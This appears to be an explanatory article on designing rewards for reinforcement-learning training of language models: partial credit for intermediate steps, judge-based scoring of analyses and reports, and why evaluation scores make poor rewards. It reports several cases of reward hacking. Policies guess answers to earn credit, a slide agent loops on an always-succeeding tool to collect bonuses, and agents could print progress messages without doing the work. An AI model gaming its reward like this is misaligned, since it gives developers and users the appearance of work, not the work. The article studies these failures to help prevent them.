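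Whether NOPO outperforms GRPO depends on how many attempts the policy gets. Xu and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on five benchmarks in code, logic and mathematics, counting a problem as solved if any of 16 answers was correct. The model solved 46.9% of problems before training, 48.9% after GRPO and 52.9% after NOPO. But on CodeContests, a single answer was correct 37.2% of the time after GRPO and only 26.9% after NOPO, barely above the 25.0% before training. With 512 attempts, the model solved 67.0% after NOPO and 48.5% after GRPO. Training only on failures, as NOPO does, preserved a variety of approaches but did little to make the best one more likely, a serious drawback for a user who wants one answer.

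A hybrid reward can use a judge to distinguish among the answers that pass. If the check is one-sided, a natural choice is r = c · j, which gives passing answers the judge's score and failing answers zero. The half-life answers then get 0.4, 0.8, 0 and 0, with advantages of +0.30, +1.51, −0.90 and −0.90. Answer A, whose only evidence of sound work is the background subtraction, gets about half the reinforcement it would under the hard gate in the table above. The judge now has to detect when the policy recalled the half-life instead of fitting the data, because the check can't.

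## Does partial credit for intermediate results help on multi-step science problems?

On a long derivation, a policy usually reaches the right final answer only if every step is right. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it solves a ten-step problem in 11% of attempts and a twenty-step problem in 1%. On the twenty-step problem, every rollout fails in 91% of groups of eight. As with a hard gate, GRPO learns nothing from such a group, even if one rollout went wrong on the last line and another on the first.

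Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, calculated how quickly the learning signal weakens as the number of steps grows. If the policy completes each of n steps with probability p, the signal-to-noise ratio of its updates falls roughly as p^(n/2) under a final-answer reward, but only as 1/√n under a reward for the share of steps completed. With p at 0.8, going from ten steps to twenty reduces the ratio to about 33% of its ten-step value under the final-answer reward and 71% under partial credit. The calculation assumes that something can reliably recognize a completed step, which is often the hard part.

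### What a program can check along the way

An intermediate check tests part of a derivation before the final answer. It can test a value, a unit, a symmetry or a limiting case (what a formula gives when some quantity becomes very small or very large). In one example problem, a 10-gram bullet flying horizontally at 300 m/s lodges in a 1.99-kilogram block hanging from a 1-meter string, and the solver must find how far the string swings from the vertical.

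1. The collision conserves momentum, so block and bullet move off at 0.01 × 300 / 2.00 = 1.5 m/s.
2. Their kinetic energy is ½ × 2.00 × 1.5² = 2.25 J.
3. They rise until gravity has absorbed that energy, at a height of 2.25 / (2.00 × 9.8) = 0.115 m.
4. The angle satisfies cos θ = 1 − 0.115, so θ = 27.7°.

A program could test whether the speed in step 1 is within 1% of 1.5 m/s, whether it has units of length over time, and whether its formula gives 300 m/s when the block has no mass. A symmetry check would test whether a bullet fired from the opposite side lifts the block to the same height.

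These checks catch different mistakes. Assuming that the collision conserves kinetic energy gives a speed of 21.2 m/s. The resulting formula passes the unit, symmetry and limiting-case checks, and only the value check catches the mistake. Dividing the bullet's momentum by the mass of the block alone gives 1.508 m/s, which is close enough to pass the value check, and the final angle is also within 1%. But this formula gives an infinite speed for a block with no mass, so it fails the limiting-case check. The training methods below rely mostly on values, probably because a limiting-case check needs a formula that the program can parse and vary.

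### Crediting the same steps differently

The simplest form of partial credit counts each correct step separately. *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) credits only the correct steps before the first error, so step scores of (1, 1, 0, 1) become (1, 1, 0, 0). Fu and colleagues' method, progressive point matching, also credits an earlier step once the answer has reached every later result that depends on it, so (1, 1, 0, 1) becomes (1, 1, 1, 1).

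The table applies these rules to five invented solutions of the pendulum problem, with each of the four steps worth 0.25.

| Solution | Correct steps | Final answer only | Every step | Unbroken run | Progressive point matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right height, wrong angle | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Finds the height from v²/2g, without the energy | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
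| Guesses the angle | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Conserves energy in the collision | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If every step counts separately, a policy can earn credit for later results that it guessed. Counting only the unbroken run prevents this, but it gives just 0.25 to a correct solution that never calculates the kinetic energy. Progressive point matching gives that solution full credit. Without it, a policy could earn more by matching the reference solution's intermediate results and never finishing than by reaching the answer another way. However, like a final-answer reward, it gives full credit to a correct guess at the angle.

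### Physics-R1: partial credit for notation

Yang (2026), in *Physics-R1*, compared a binary reward with a dense one, meaning a reward with more graded feedback. The binary reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The dense reward adds up five parts:

- 1 for a correct final answer
- 0.1 for putting any answer in the required box
- 0.15 if the solution contains units and a units library recognizes all of them
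- 0.2 if it contains a fraction whose numerator and denominator both parse
- −0.25 if the answer violates an energy or momentum balance by more than 5%, for problems whose annotations include one

Yang then clips the total to between −1 and 1. None of the parts checks an intermediate result, despite the physical vocabulary. The units only have to be present, the fraction can be irrelevant, and the balance tests the final answer again. A response with a wrong answer and no correct steps can earn 0.45.

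Yang illustrates the effect with eight rollouts on a problem whose answer is 19.6 N. The advantages below follow from the clipped rewards and differ slightly from the ones Yang prints.

| Final answer | Units | Fraction | Total | After clipping | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.6 | yes | yes | 1.45 | 1 | +0.96 |
| 19.6 | yes | no | 1.25 | 1 | +0.96 |
| 19.6 | no | yes | 1.30 | 1 | +0.96 |
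| 19.6 | no | no | 1.10 | 1 | +0.96 |
| 42.0 | yes | yes | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| 19.8 | yes | no | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.96 |
| 42.0 | no | yes | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.83 |
| none | no | no | 0 | 0 | −1.59 |

A correct answer alone earns the maximum reward, so after clipping, all correct answers score the same. The other parts can only rank wrong answers, and they do so by notation. The answer of 42.0 with units and a fraction is penalized less than half as much as the answer of 19.8, which misses the target by 1%. Under the binary reward, every wrong answer here would have an advantage of −1. Yang found that the dense reward changed the order of 14.3% of rollout pairs within groups, and that 87% of those changes were among wrong answers.

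Clipping did little harm in this case because it erased only differences in notation. With real intermediate checks, it would erase useful information about which correct answers had sound derivations. A developer could avoid this loss by making the parts add up to 1, with the final answer worth, say, 0.6.

Yang trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model on 2,268 physics problems, one with each reward, and compared them after 60 training steps. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

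| Test | Before training | Dense | Binary | Binary minus dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhyX, 1,000 questions (multiple choice) | 73.7 | 78.3 | 78.0 | −0.3 |
| PhyX, 3,000 questions (multiple choice) | 74.4 | 77.5 | 76.9 | −0.6 |
| PhysReason | 23.9 | 23.3 | 32.2 | +8.9 |
| PhysUniBench, open-ended | 35.3 | 37.7 | 37.0 | −0.7 |
| OlympiadBench-Physics | 39.3 | 40.5 | 45.4 | +4.9 |
| PhysOlym-A | 8.0 | 19.2 | 25.6 | +6.4 |

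The binary reward scored clearly higher on three of the four open-ended tests, and the rest were close to ties. The size of its lead on PhysReason is uncertain because the comparison used one random seed. Over three seeds, the binary reward averaged 39.6% on that test, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Its leads on OlympiadBench-Physics and PhysOlym-A are more convincing, since the binary runs varied by less than 2 points there. A language model graded the open-ended answers, and when Yang substituted another judge, the binary-reward model's gain over the untrained model on PhysReason shrank from 8.3 points to 2.8.

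A more basic limitation is that Yang filtered out problems the policy never solved, which are the ones where partial credit should help most. The experiment is therefore good evidence against rewarding notation when the final answer already provides a signal, but little evidence about credit for correct intermediate results.

In *Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing that in physics. They added a judge's rubric score to rewards for the final answer and format. The rubrics had 8 to 12 criteria, on matters such as the physical model and how the calculation was carried out. Removing the rubric score lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's average on five physics benchmarks from 30.7% to 29.4%. The effect is small but opposite in sign to Yang's, and the extra reward here depended on the content of the derivation.

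### Are the subproblems a reward or a hint?

Jiang and colleagues work in mathematics, where checking intermediate answers is easier. A language model rewrites the reference solution to each hard problem as four subproblems with checkable answers, the last of which is the original problem. For half of the rollouts in a group, the prompt contains all four subproblems, and the model being trained answers each one in its own marked block. A program grades the blocks and keeps the unbroken run of correct ones. The method computes a separate advantage for each block and applies it only to the text in that block. For the other half of the rollouts, the prompt contains only the original problem, and the reward is an ordinary final-answer reward.

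This arrangement gives the policy a training signal even when no rollout solves the original problem. In a group of eight rollouts, four receive the subproblems. If each has a 1% chance of solving the original problem, all four fail it 96% of the time. But if each has a 50% chance of solving the first subproblem, their scores on it are not all the same 88% of the time.

An ablation on a 4-billion-parameter model separated the effect of seeing the subproblems from the effect of earning credit for them. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

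| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO on the original problems | 40.3% |
| Subproblems shown, only the last one graded | 43.9% |
| Subproblems shown, each graded separately | 41.9% |
| Subproblems shown, unbroken run credited | 44.2% |

Of the 3.9 points gained, 3.6 came from showing the subproblems. Crediting them added only 0.3 points on average, but the effect on individual tests was larger. Accuracy rose from 14.0% to 16.5% on AIME 2024 and fell from 54.8% to 52.4% on AMC. Grading each subproblem separately did worse than giving no intermediate credit at all. This supports the unbroken-run rule but gives little support to dense credit in general.

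The subproblems seem to work best as a sequence. When Jiang and colleagues split them into separate training questions, the average was only 41.7%. The average also rose with longer sequences, from 41.8% with two subproblems to 44.2% with four.

The unbroken-run rule also has weaknesses. The policy receives all the subproblems at once, so it could earn credit for a step by copying the answer from a later subproblem. In one published example, subproblem 2 includes the formula that answers subproblem 1. An ambiguous subproblem can also block credit for everything after it, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, so each additional subproblem is another place where a correct solution can lose credit.

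### The advantage grows with length

Progressive point matching splits each rollout into segments and rewards each segment for the intermediate results, called points, that it adds. It takes these points from a single reference solution. Fu and colleagues tested it on GSM-Infinite, a set of synthetic mathematics problems of adjustable length. A program can't easily recognize the points in free text, so a Gemini model judged which ones a rollout had reached. The table shows success rates after equal amounts of training, for problems that need at least 8, 16 or 24 steps.

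| Reward | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Final answer | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Logical correctness of each segment | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Points, credited to the whole rollout | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Points, credited to each segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

On the shortest problems, crediting each segment did slightly worse than rewarding the final answer. On the 16-step problems, it raised the success rate almost fivefold. At 24 steps, partial credit helped only when it went to the segment responsible for it. Rewarding segments for being logically correct didn't help on the long problems, perhaps because a valid step may not bring the answer closer.

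The results on real competition problems were less consistent. Compared with a final-answer reward, progressive point matching raised single-attempt accuracy from 35.4% to 37.9% on HMMT 2025 but lowered it from 56.0% to 53.5% on AIME 2025. On a set of problems that the untrained model had failed in all 16 attempts, the method outperformed every alternative that Fu and colleagues tried.

Guessing was still a problem with partial credit. Fu and colleagues trained one policy with a limit of 4,000 tokens per answer and another with a limit of 8,000, then allowed both 16,000 tokens at test time. The policy trained with the larger limit did worse because it had learned to guess an answer and stop early. The researchers suspect that 8,000 tokens were enough for guesses to earn rewards but too few for careful solutions. The policy limited to 4,000 tokens never reached a correct final answer in training,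 so it could earn rewards only for intermediate results.

This conflicts with Yang's result less than it seems to, because Yang's dense reward was for notation on problems the policy could sometimes solve, while Fu and colleagues rewarded progress toward the answer and gained most on problems too long for the policy to solve by chance. It is uncertain whether their method would work as well in physics, since a judge would have to recognize physical reasoning as reliably as it recognizes quantities in a synthetic problem.

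### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Potential-based shaping adds intermediate bonuses while guaranteeing that they don't change which policy is best. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026), in *Learning to Present*, give the standard formula. When a rollout moves from state s to state s′, it earns a bonus of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The potential Φ measures progress, and γ is the discount on future rewards. For a derivation, the state is the text so far, and Φ could be the number of steps solved. Over a whole rollout of T moves, the discounted bonuses add up to γ^T · Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), because the potentials in between cancel. The guarantee holds if

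- Φ depends only on the state and stays fixed during training,
- the bonus uses the same discount as the original reward,
- Φ is zero in every final state, and
- the reward includes no other bonuses.

The bonuses then add up to −Φ(s₀), the same amount for every rollout on the same prompt.

With no discount, a pendulum solution that gets the height right and the angle wrong earns +1 three times and then −3 at the end. The guarantee requires the bonuses to cancel like this. If GRPO gives each rollout a single total reward, a group of failures is as uninformative as before, so shaping can help only if the algorithm credits individual steps.

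Fu and colleagues point out that progressive point matching uses the same differences in potential but lets failed rollouts keep their credit. They prove that the best policies are the same as under a final-answer reward if some policy can reach the answer every time. Without that condition, partial credit can favor the wrong policy. Suppose a risky approach to the pendulum problem succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise earns nothing, while a cautious one always finds the height but never the angle. The risky approach averages 1.6 of the 4 points, while the cautious one earns 3 without ever solving the problem. The condition is least likely to hold on very hard problems, where partial credit is most needed.

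The condition about other bonuses matters too. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam trained an agent to make slides. Each action earned the resulting change in slide quality, plus 0.01 if the action succeeded. They describe this reward as potential-based shaping, but the 0.01 lies outside the potential. After 1,000 training steps, the agent spent all 35 turns calling a review tool that always succeeded. It collected 0.35 in bonuses and made no slides. The researchers also blame the small group size of two and the lack of a penalty for drifting from the original model.

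Another way to limit the damage is to keep partial credit far below the reward for success. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, did this with an agent that writes machine-learning programs. A failed program gets −10 plus 0.1 for each stage it completes, such as loading data or training a model, so one that fails after completing five stages gets −9.5. A valid program gets its test score, usually between −1 and 1. In an ablation on three tasks, average scores rose faster with partial credit than without it.

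Their program detects each stage by looking for a printed message. A separate, frozen copy of the model inserts the print statements, because the agent could otherwise learn to print the messages without doing the work.

### When only the final answer is known

Jiang and colleagues and Fu and colleagues extract intermediate results from full reference solutions, but many science datasets provide only a final answer. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Who Teaches Which Token?*, derive the missing checkpoints as follows:

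1. A language model solves the problem.
2. A program compares its final answer with the known one and rejects the solution if they don't match.
3. Steps from an accepted solution become checkpoints if a program can verify them.

Xu and Zhang published this method in September 2026 as part of verifier-gated distillation. Distillation trains one model to imitate another's predictions. The checkpoints and rubrics for open-ended questions contribute to the GRPO reward and determine which of four specialist models may teach the policy. When the policy fails a criterion, a specialist teaches that criterion only if its own answer does better on it. The specialist influences only the parts of the policy's answer to which it assigns the lowest probability.

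Adding selective teaching to GRPO raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on scientific reasoning from 53.0% to 55.0%. Without the gate that selects specialists, accuracy was 50.6%. The GRPO baseline used the same criteria in its reward, so these results show the value of selective teaching. They don't show whether the derived checkpoints were correct or worked better than the final answer alone.

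A solution can reach the right answer through wrong steps, and Xu and Zhang report no separate check of the steps they keep. Suppose the model that solves the pendulum problem uses the bullet's mass instead of the combined mass in both energy formulas. It gets a kinetic energy of 0.011 J instead of 2.25 J, but the mass cancels, so the height and angle are still correct. The filter accepts the solution, so the checker then credits 0.011 J and rejects 2.25 J. Under the unbroken-run rule, every sound solution that states the energy would stop earning credit after the first step. Progressive point matching would reduce the lost credit, because a solution that reaches the height or the angle would also get credit for the energy.

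Even a correct checkpoint can penalize a valid alternative solution. For example, a solution can find the height from v²/2g without calculating the kinetic energy. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics, which also come from model-written solutions, may miss valid formulations. Asking for each intermediate result explicitly, as Jiang and colleagues do, makes the requirement fairer, but it also reveals to the policy which route to take.

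Several independent solutions to the same problem would help with both weaknesses. A developer could keep a checkpoint only if different models arrive at the same value, and make it optional if some correct solutions don't use it. Mistakes that the models share would still go undetected. A developer could also adapt a procedure that Fu and colleagues use to tune their judge. They give the policy increasingly long portions of the reference solution and measure how often it reaches the answer. If giving the policy a checkpoint doesn't make it more likely to succeed, the checkpoint may be wrong or irrelevant.

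Until the checkpoints are trustworthy, it is safer to give every correct final answer the full reward and use the checkpoints only to rank incorrect ones. Clipping had this effect in Yang's dense reward, but the extra parts of the reward ranked incorrect answers by notation instead of progress. With full reward for every correct answer, a solution loses no reward for taking a valid alternative route, but a lucky guess gets the same reward as a complete derivation.

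## How are data analyses and research reports scored when only parts can be re-run?

The intermediate results of a data analysis usually come from code, so a program can often reproduce them by re-running the code, but the step from those results to a conclusion can't be re-run. Graders for analytical work differ in how much code they run and, just as importantly, in how much of the evidence the judge sees.

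### Tying each claim to the code

Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGraph*, train an agent that answers questions about data files by writing Python. The agent must record every conclusion as a claim, using one of two functions. Bind inserts the value of an existing variable into a sentence, and infer derives a new claim from earlier ones and requires a written reason. In one example, warehouse A holds 120 units, uses 30 a day and waits six days for a delivery. The code calculates that A will run out in four days. The agent uses bind to turn that number into a claim, then uses infer to conclude that A should be restocked first.

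The main part of the training reward is

R = 0.40 · process + 0.15 · inference + 0.35 · outcome.

- Process is the share of the agent's actions whose code runs without an error.
- Inference is a judge's average verdict on the infer steps, with +1 for a valid step and −1 for an invalid one. It is 0 if there are no such steps.
- Outcome is a judge's score for the submitted claims, from 0 to 3, divided by 3.

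Further terms penalize answers that are too long and failures to submit an answer, and the total is clipped to between −0.3 and 0.8. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scores both judged parts.

Code does the arithmetic, but the checker in this reward tests only whether the code runs. The judge compares the result with the known answer. When a question has a known answer, the judge's prompt contains the question, that answer and the submitted claims, but none of the agent's evidence. Open-ended research tasks have no known answer, so the judge gets a summary of what the agent observed, limited to six messages of 280 characters each. In one of Jin and colleagues' case studies, the agent took 29 turns and produced 33 final claims, so a summary of that length would leave about 50 characters of evidence per claim.

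The weights can also give a less correct answer a higher reward than a fully correct one. If all the code runs, a fully correct answer with no infer steps earns 0.75, while an answer that the judge scores 2 out of 3 earns 0.78 if it includes a valid inference. Among answers with valid inferences, clipping reduces the extra reward for scoring 3 instead of 2 from 0.117 to 0.017.

The bind function guarantees that a number came from a variable, but not that the sentence around it is true. In the same case study, a report on card payments, one claim gives fee rates of 10 to 99%, with a mean of 54.3%. The numbers come from the fee table, but merchants are unlikely to give up half of every payment in fees, so the agent probably misread the units.

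Jin and colleagues compared the full reward with two alternatives. The grounding rate in the table is the share of an answer's claims that a judge finds supported by the recorded evidence.

| Training | Overall score on four benchmarks | Grounding rate |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of example analyses only | 70.4 | 85.3% |
| Then reinforcement learning, outcome reward only | 65.4 | 76.5% |
| Then reinforcement learning, full reward | 73.7 | 87.6% |

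Compared with no reinforcement learning, training on the outcome reward alone improved results on one benchmark with several tables per task but lowered them on the other three. Jin and colleagues attribute the drop to long correct answers, which have more tokens to reinforce than short ones and so push the policy toward redundant derivations. The ablation removed the process and inference rewards together, so it doesn't show whether the checker or the judge had been preventing this drift.

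A high grounding rate does not guarantee a good answer. A version that skipped imitating complete analyses had a grounding rate of 95.0% but an overall score of only 37.8.

### Comparing queries or taking three votes

*Sports Agent* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, built at the Chinese company Alibaba, that answers questions about sports by querying databases in SQL, the standard query language. Some questions have a reference query, and for these a program tests the agent's result by running both queries and comparing what they return. On questions with two stages, a correct first stage earns 0.7, and a correct second stage adds 0.3 only if the first was also correct.

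Matching results don't prove that the queries mean the same thing. A query for a player's career goals returns the same number as one for this season's goals if the player is a rookie. Before the comparison, the program also removes some operators as irrelevant, including DISTINCT, which drops duplicates. Removing DISTINCT is harmless in a list of names, but inside a count it can change the result from the number of scorers to the number of goals.

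Open-ended questions have no reference query, so a judge, Qwen3.7-Max, reads the question, the agent's queries and their results. It votes three times on whether the agent resolved the question, and the reward is the share of positive votes. The judge does not read the final written answer, so the agent could query the data correctly and then misdescribe what it found. For both kinds of question, a format check can reduce a positive reward to zero.

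Repeating the vote reduces random error but can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time. It may also cause more groups of rollouts to train the policy on noise, because Chen and colleagues discard groups whose rewards are nearly all equal and normalize the rewards in the rest. Suppose a group contains eight equally good analyses and each vote has a 95% chance of being positive. The rewards differ in 34% of such groups with one vote per analysis and in 71% with three. The differences are smaller with three votes, but normalization enlarges them again.

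Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 96.7% to 97.8% on 200 routine sports questions and from 70.7% to 74.0% on 100 hard ones. On BIRD-Interact, a public benchmark of interactive database tasks, the score on the smaller set rose from 28.4% to 54.0%. That benchmark also gives 0.7 for the first stage and 0.3 for the second, so some of the larger gain may come from training on tasks of the same form. Chen and colleagues don't report results with the checker or the judge removed.

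### Scoring a written report

Research reports contain less that can be re-run than data analyses do. *AgentCPM-Report* (2026) describes an agent that searches for sources and writes research reports. During one stage of training, programs check properties such as length and the number of citations, and measure how far the retrieved and cited documents overlap with a reference set. Model judges score qualities such as coverage and depth, and penalize unsupported claims. High overlap shows that the agent found the expected documents, but not that those documents support the sentences that cite them.

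The agent's overall score on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks, rose from 46.7 to 48.8 after this stage, and to 50.1 after another stage that rewarded the quality of the whole report. These results don't separate the programs' contribution from the judges'. On another benchmark, the final agent got the maximum score of 100 for depth, breadth and insight, so the judge's scores could not measure any further improvement in them.

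### A reviewer that runs its own checks

In *AdaPRA* (Naik, Chari and colleagues, 2026), the judge can also run code. It is an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that reviews another agent's work on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site. The judge can read the other agent's files and full transcript but can't change them. It writes and runs checks in a separate workspace, then estimates how likely the work is to meet each criterion and how much that criterion matters at this stage. The other agent sees only the important criteria that it has probably failed, with suggested fixes.

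Running code matters because some errors leave no trace in the transcript. In one competition, the working agent had to classify short voice recordings. A wrong file path made every recording load as silence without raising an error, and the agent labeled all 158,538 of them "unknown". The reviewer noticed that the predicted probabilities were identical and traced the problem to the path.

The review starts from 19 criteria, 17 of which a model extracted from earlier runs. The reviewer can add, rewrite or retire criteria for each task, but across four sets of runs it added 177, rewrote one and retired none.

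The table gives the average leaderboard percentile for the best of five attempts.

| Setup | 38 easier competitions | 54 harder competitions |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 60.8 | 25.5 |
| Full reviewer | 69.0 | 36.1 |
| Reviewer can't change the criteria | 67.3 | 31.8 |
| Reviewer can't run code | 63.0 | 31.8 |
| DataPRM, a smaller reviewer that runs code but has no rubric | 54.6 | 23.1 |

When the reviewer could only read and not run code, it lost most of its benefit on the easier competitions but kept more than half on the harder ones, where the loss wasn't statistically significant. Running code also changed which criteria the reviewer added. On the easier competitions, 35% of them tested statistics of the predictions, compared with 3% when it could only read. But running code isn't enough to make a reviewer useful, since the agent did worse with DataPRM, which also ran code, than with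 no reviewer.

These gains come from feedback during a task, not from training. Naik and colleagues leave training on the reviewer's scores to future work. Such training would be expensive, since the reviewer already accounts for 75% of the cost of a run on the harder competitions.

### When the execution and the report disagree

In *DMAIC-Bench*, Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) score an agent's execution and its written report separately, so it is possible to see how often the two disagree. The benchmark has 97 tasks based on industrial quality control. In each task, an early result determines whether a later analysis is valid. For example, capability indices, which describe how well a process stays within its specifications, mean little if a control chart shows that the process is unstable. An agent that finds instability should stop or switch to another analysis.

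A program compares the agent's record of its work with a reference solution. The score is

R = H · (1 − U) · I,

where H is the harmonic mean of four measures: the share of required methods the agent used, the share of its methods that were appropriate, its numerical accuracy, and the share of its decisions to continue, switch or stop that were right. U penalizes violated statistical assumptions. I is 0 if the agent accessed withheld data and 1 otherwise. The harmonic mean limits how far strength in one measure can make up for weakness in another. An agent that is perfect on three measures and gets half its decisions right has an H of 0.8, and one that gets every decision wrong has an H of 0. With a misuse penalty of 0.25, the first agent's score would fall to 0.6.

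Across 13 models, agents made the right choice 92% of the time when they should have continued, but only 19% of the time when they should have stopped or switched. In 174 cases, the agent correctly calculated a diagnostic that ruled out an analysis, then ran that analysis anyway. The combined score obscures this weakness. The models' average scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.66, but none made the right choice more than 25% of the time when it should have stopped or switched.

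The program counts any forbidden calculation as an error, even if the report never uses the result. Human experts therefore read a sample of the reports. Of 32 reports from runs that had wrongly continued, 17 stated the invalid conclusion or recommended an action based on it. The other 15 left out the invalid result or used an alternative that the experts accepted.

| Correct decision | Program: execution correct | Experts: report correct |
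|---|---|---|
| Stop or switch (40 reports, weighted to represent all such decisions) | 17% | 50% |
| Continue (20 reports) | 90% | 75% |

Some reports properly ignored an invalid result, and using the program's verdict as a hard gate would give them no credit. Others claimed more than a valid analysis supported, so correct execution doesn't guarantee a sound report. The sample is small, especially in the second row. A judge model could in principle replace the experts, but three language models that read the reports agreed only moderately with the experts.

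### PaperBench and FrontierScience

OpenAI's *PaperBench* (2025) requires agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The rubrics, written with the papers' authors, contain 8,316 individually graded requirements, about 416 per paper. A program runs the agent's code in a fresh attempt to reproduce the results, and a judge then marks each requirement as passed or failed.

As *PaperBench* sets out, there are three kinds of requirement:

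- Code development: the agent wrote a component correctly. The judge reads the source code.
- Execution: the relevant step actually ran. The judge also reads the script that runs the code and its log.
- Result match: the output reproduces a result in the paper.

The requirements form a tree. Each branch's score is the weighted average of the scores below it, and the root's score is the final grade. The judge uses the results of running the code as evidence, but those results don't decide any requirement by themselves. Code that never runs can still earn credit for being written correctly.

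At launch in April 2025, the best agent scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, machine-learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. These scores date from early 2025 and are weak evidence of how the much stronger agents available now would perform.

FrontierScience, also from OpenAI, divides the scoring by question instead. Its public set has 100 olympiad-style questions in physics, chemistry and biology, and 60 research tasks written by scientists. An olympiad answer is a number, an expression or a short phrase that can be matched against a reference. A research answer gets up to 10 points on a rubric. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems*, GPT-5 grades the research answers, and each research task should take a person at least three to five hours.

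GPT-5.2 led OpenAI's initial evaluation with 77% on the olympiad questions and 25% on the research tasks. Newer models have since replaced it, so these aren't current top scores. The gap between the two scores doesn't measure how much harder judgment is than calculation, because the two sets contain different questions and use different grading methods. OpenAI also discarded some questions that its internal models answered correctly, which may put its models at a slight disadvantage.

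### Why a good evaluation can be a poor reward

An evaluation compares systems that already exist, so a grader's mistakes affect the ranking only if they favor some systems over others. Suppose the judge in the half-life task doesn't read the code and gives 4 of the rubric's 10 points to any answer that claims to have subtracted the background. If every system makes this claim falsely in 5% of its answers, each system's average score rises by 0.02 on a 0-to-1 scale and the ranking stays the same.

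Now suppose the same judge supplies the reward for training, and eight rollouts are alike except that one makes the false claim. The judge scores that rollout higher, so it gets a GRPO advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38. The group's entire training signal then comes from a judging error that was too rare to matter in the evaluation. Evaluating the judge on a fixed set of answers gives little warning of this, because no one optimized those answers against the judge.

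Random errors in a judge's scores also matter more in training than in evaluation. If the score for each answer has a random error of 0.2, a system's average over 100 tasks has an error of only 0.02. GRPO compares the scores of individual answers to the same prompt, and each of those scores still has an error of 0.2.

*VeriGraph* shows that a score's usefulness for evaluation can differ greatly from its usefulness for training. Jin and colleagues gave 50 final answers to two different judge models, which usually agreed on which were correct. That agreement is some reassurance for evaluation, but training on judged outcomes alone made the agent worse. The process reward would be nearly useless for ranking competent agents, whose code usually runs, but Jin and colleagues found it helpful early in training, when malformed code was the main problem.

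The mix of tasks can also skew the reward. In DMAIC-Bench, continuing is the right choice at 248 of 300 decisions, so a policy rewarded for each correct decision could score up to 83% by never stopping. Peng and colleagues avoid this problem in their evaluation by reporting the two kinds of decision separately, but a single training reward would need to balance them.

Cost is another obstacle. DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero on 512 rollouts per step. Grading that many PaperBench submissions would take about 213,000 judgments per step, in addition to running the code. A developer would have to use a cheaper judge or a shorter rubric, and the judge accuracy measured for PaperBench wouldn't apply to either.

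A grader's scores are also weaker evidence of improvement once they are used as the reward. The Kaggle results for AdaPRA are convincing partly because neither the working agent nor the reviewer saw the leaderboard scores during a run. Anyone who trains on the reviewer's judgments would also need to keep the leaderboard scores out of the reward.

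## What happens to the parts of an answer that nothing scores?

Every reward omits some qualities of an answer. Even the full rubric for the half-life task has no criterion for readable code. According to a well-known argument from economics, training will make the omitted qualities worse if effort is limited, because optimization moves effort away from them and toward the qualities the reward covers. Language models meet the argument's assumptions only some of the time.

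### Teachers, piece rates and limited effort

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies contracts for jobs with several parts. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to concentrate on the basic skills being tested. Similarly, a factory worker who earns a fixed amount per item may make more items of lower quality.

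In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker chooses how much effort, t₁ to tₙ, to put into each of n tasks, weighing pay against the cost of effort. The main results assume this cost depends only on total effort, t₁ + … + tₙ, so higher pay for one task draws effort away from the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer can measure part of the job well. They also find that the incentive for one task should be weaker when the tasks competing with it are harder to measure.

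Training has no exact equivalent of a fixed wage. The closest is to leave the policy untrained on the task, so that it stays as careful as it already is. Lowering the checker's weight wouldn't weaken the incentive, because GRPO cancels the weight when no other score varies. They also advise giving the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another, which carries over more easily. A developer could train one model to find the half-life and use a different one to write the interpretation.

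*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes how closely this problem resembles the design of AI rewards, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalize the resemblance in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the world by L attributes that people value, only some of which affect the reward. Because resources are limited, raising one attribute eventually requires lowering another. If an optimizer settles on a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum there. Otherwise, the optimizer could earn more by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and spending the freed resources on a rewarded one.

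The paper's example is a content recommendation site with four goals: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Each goal has a score, and the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. If each score starts at 5, their total is 20. Rewarding only ad revenue and engagement quality raises those two scores to 7.1 each and lowers the other two to 0. The reward rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total of all four scores falls from 20 to 14.1.

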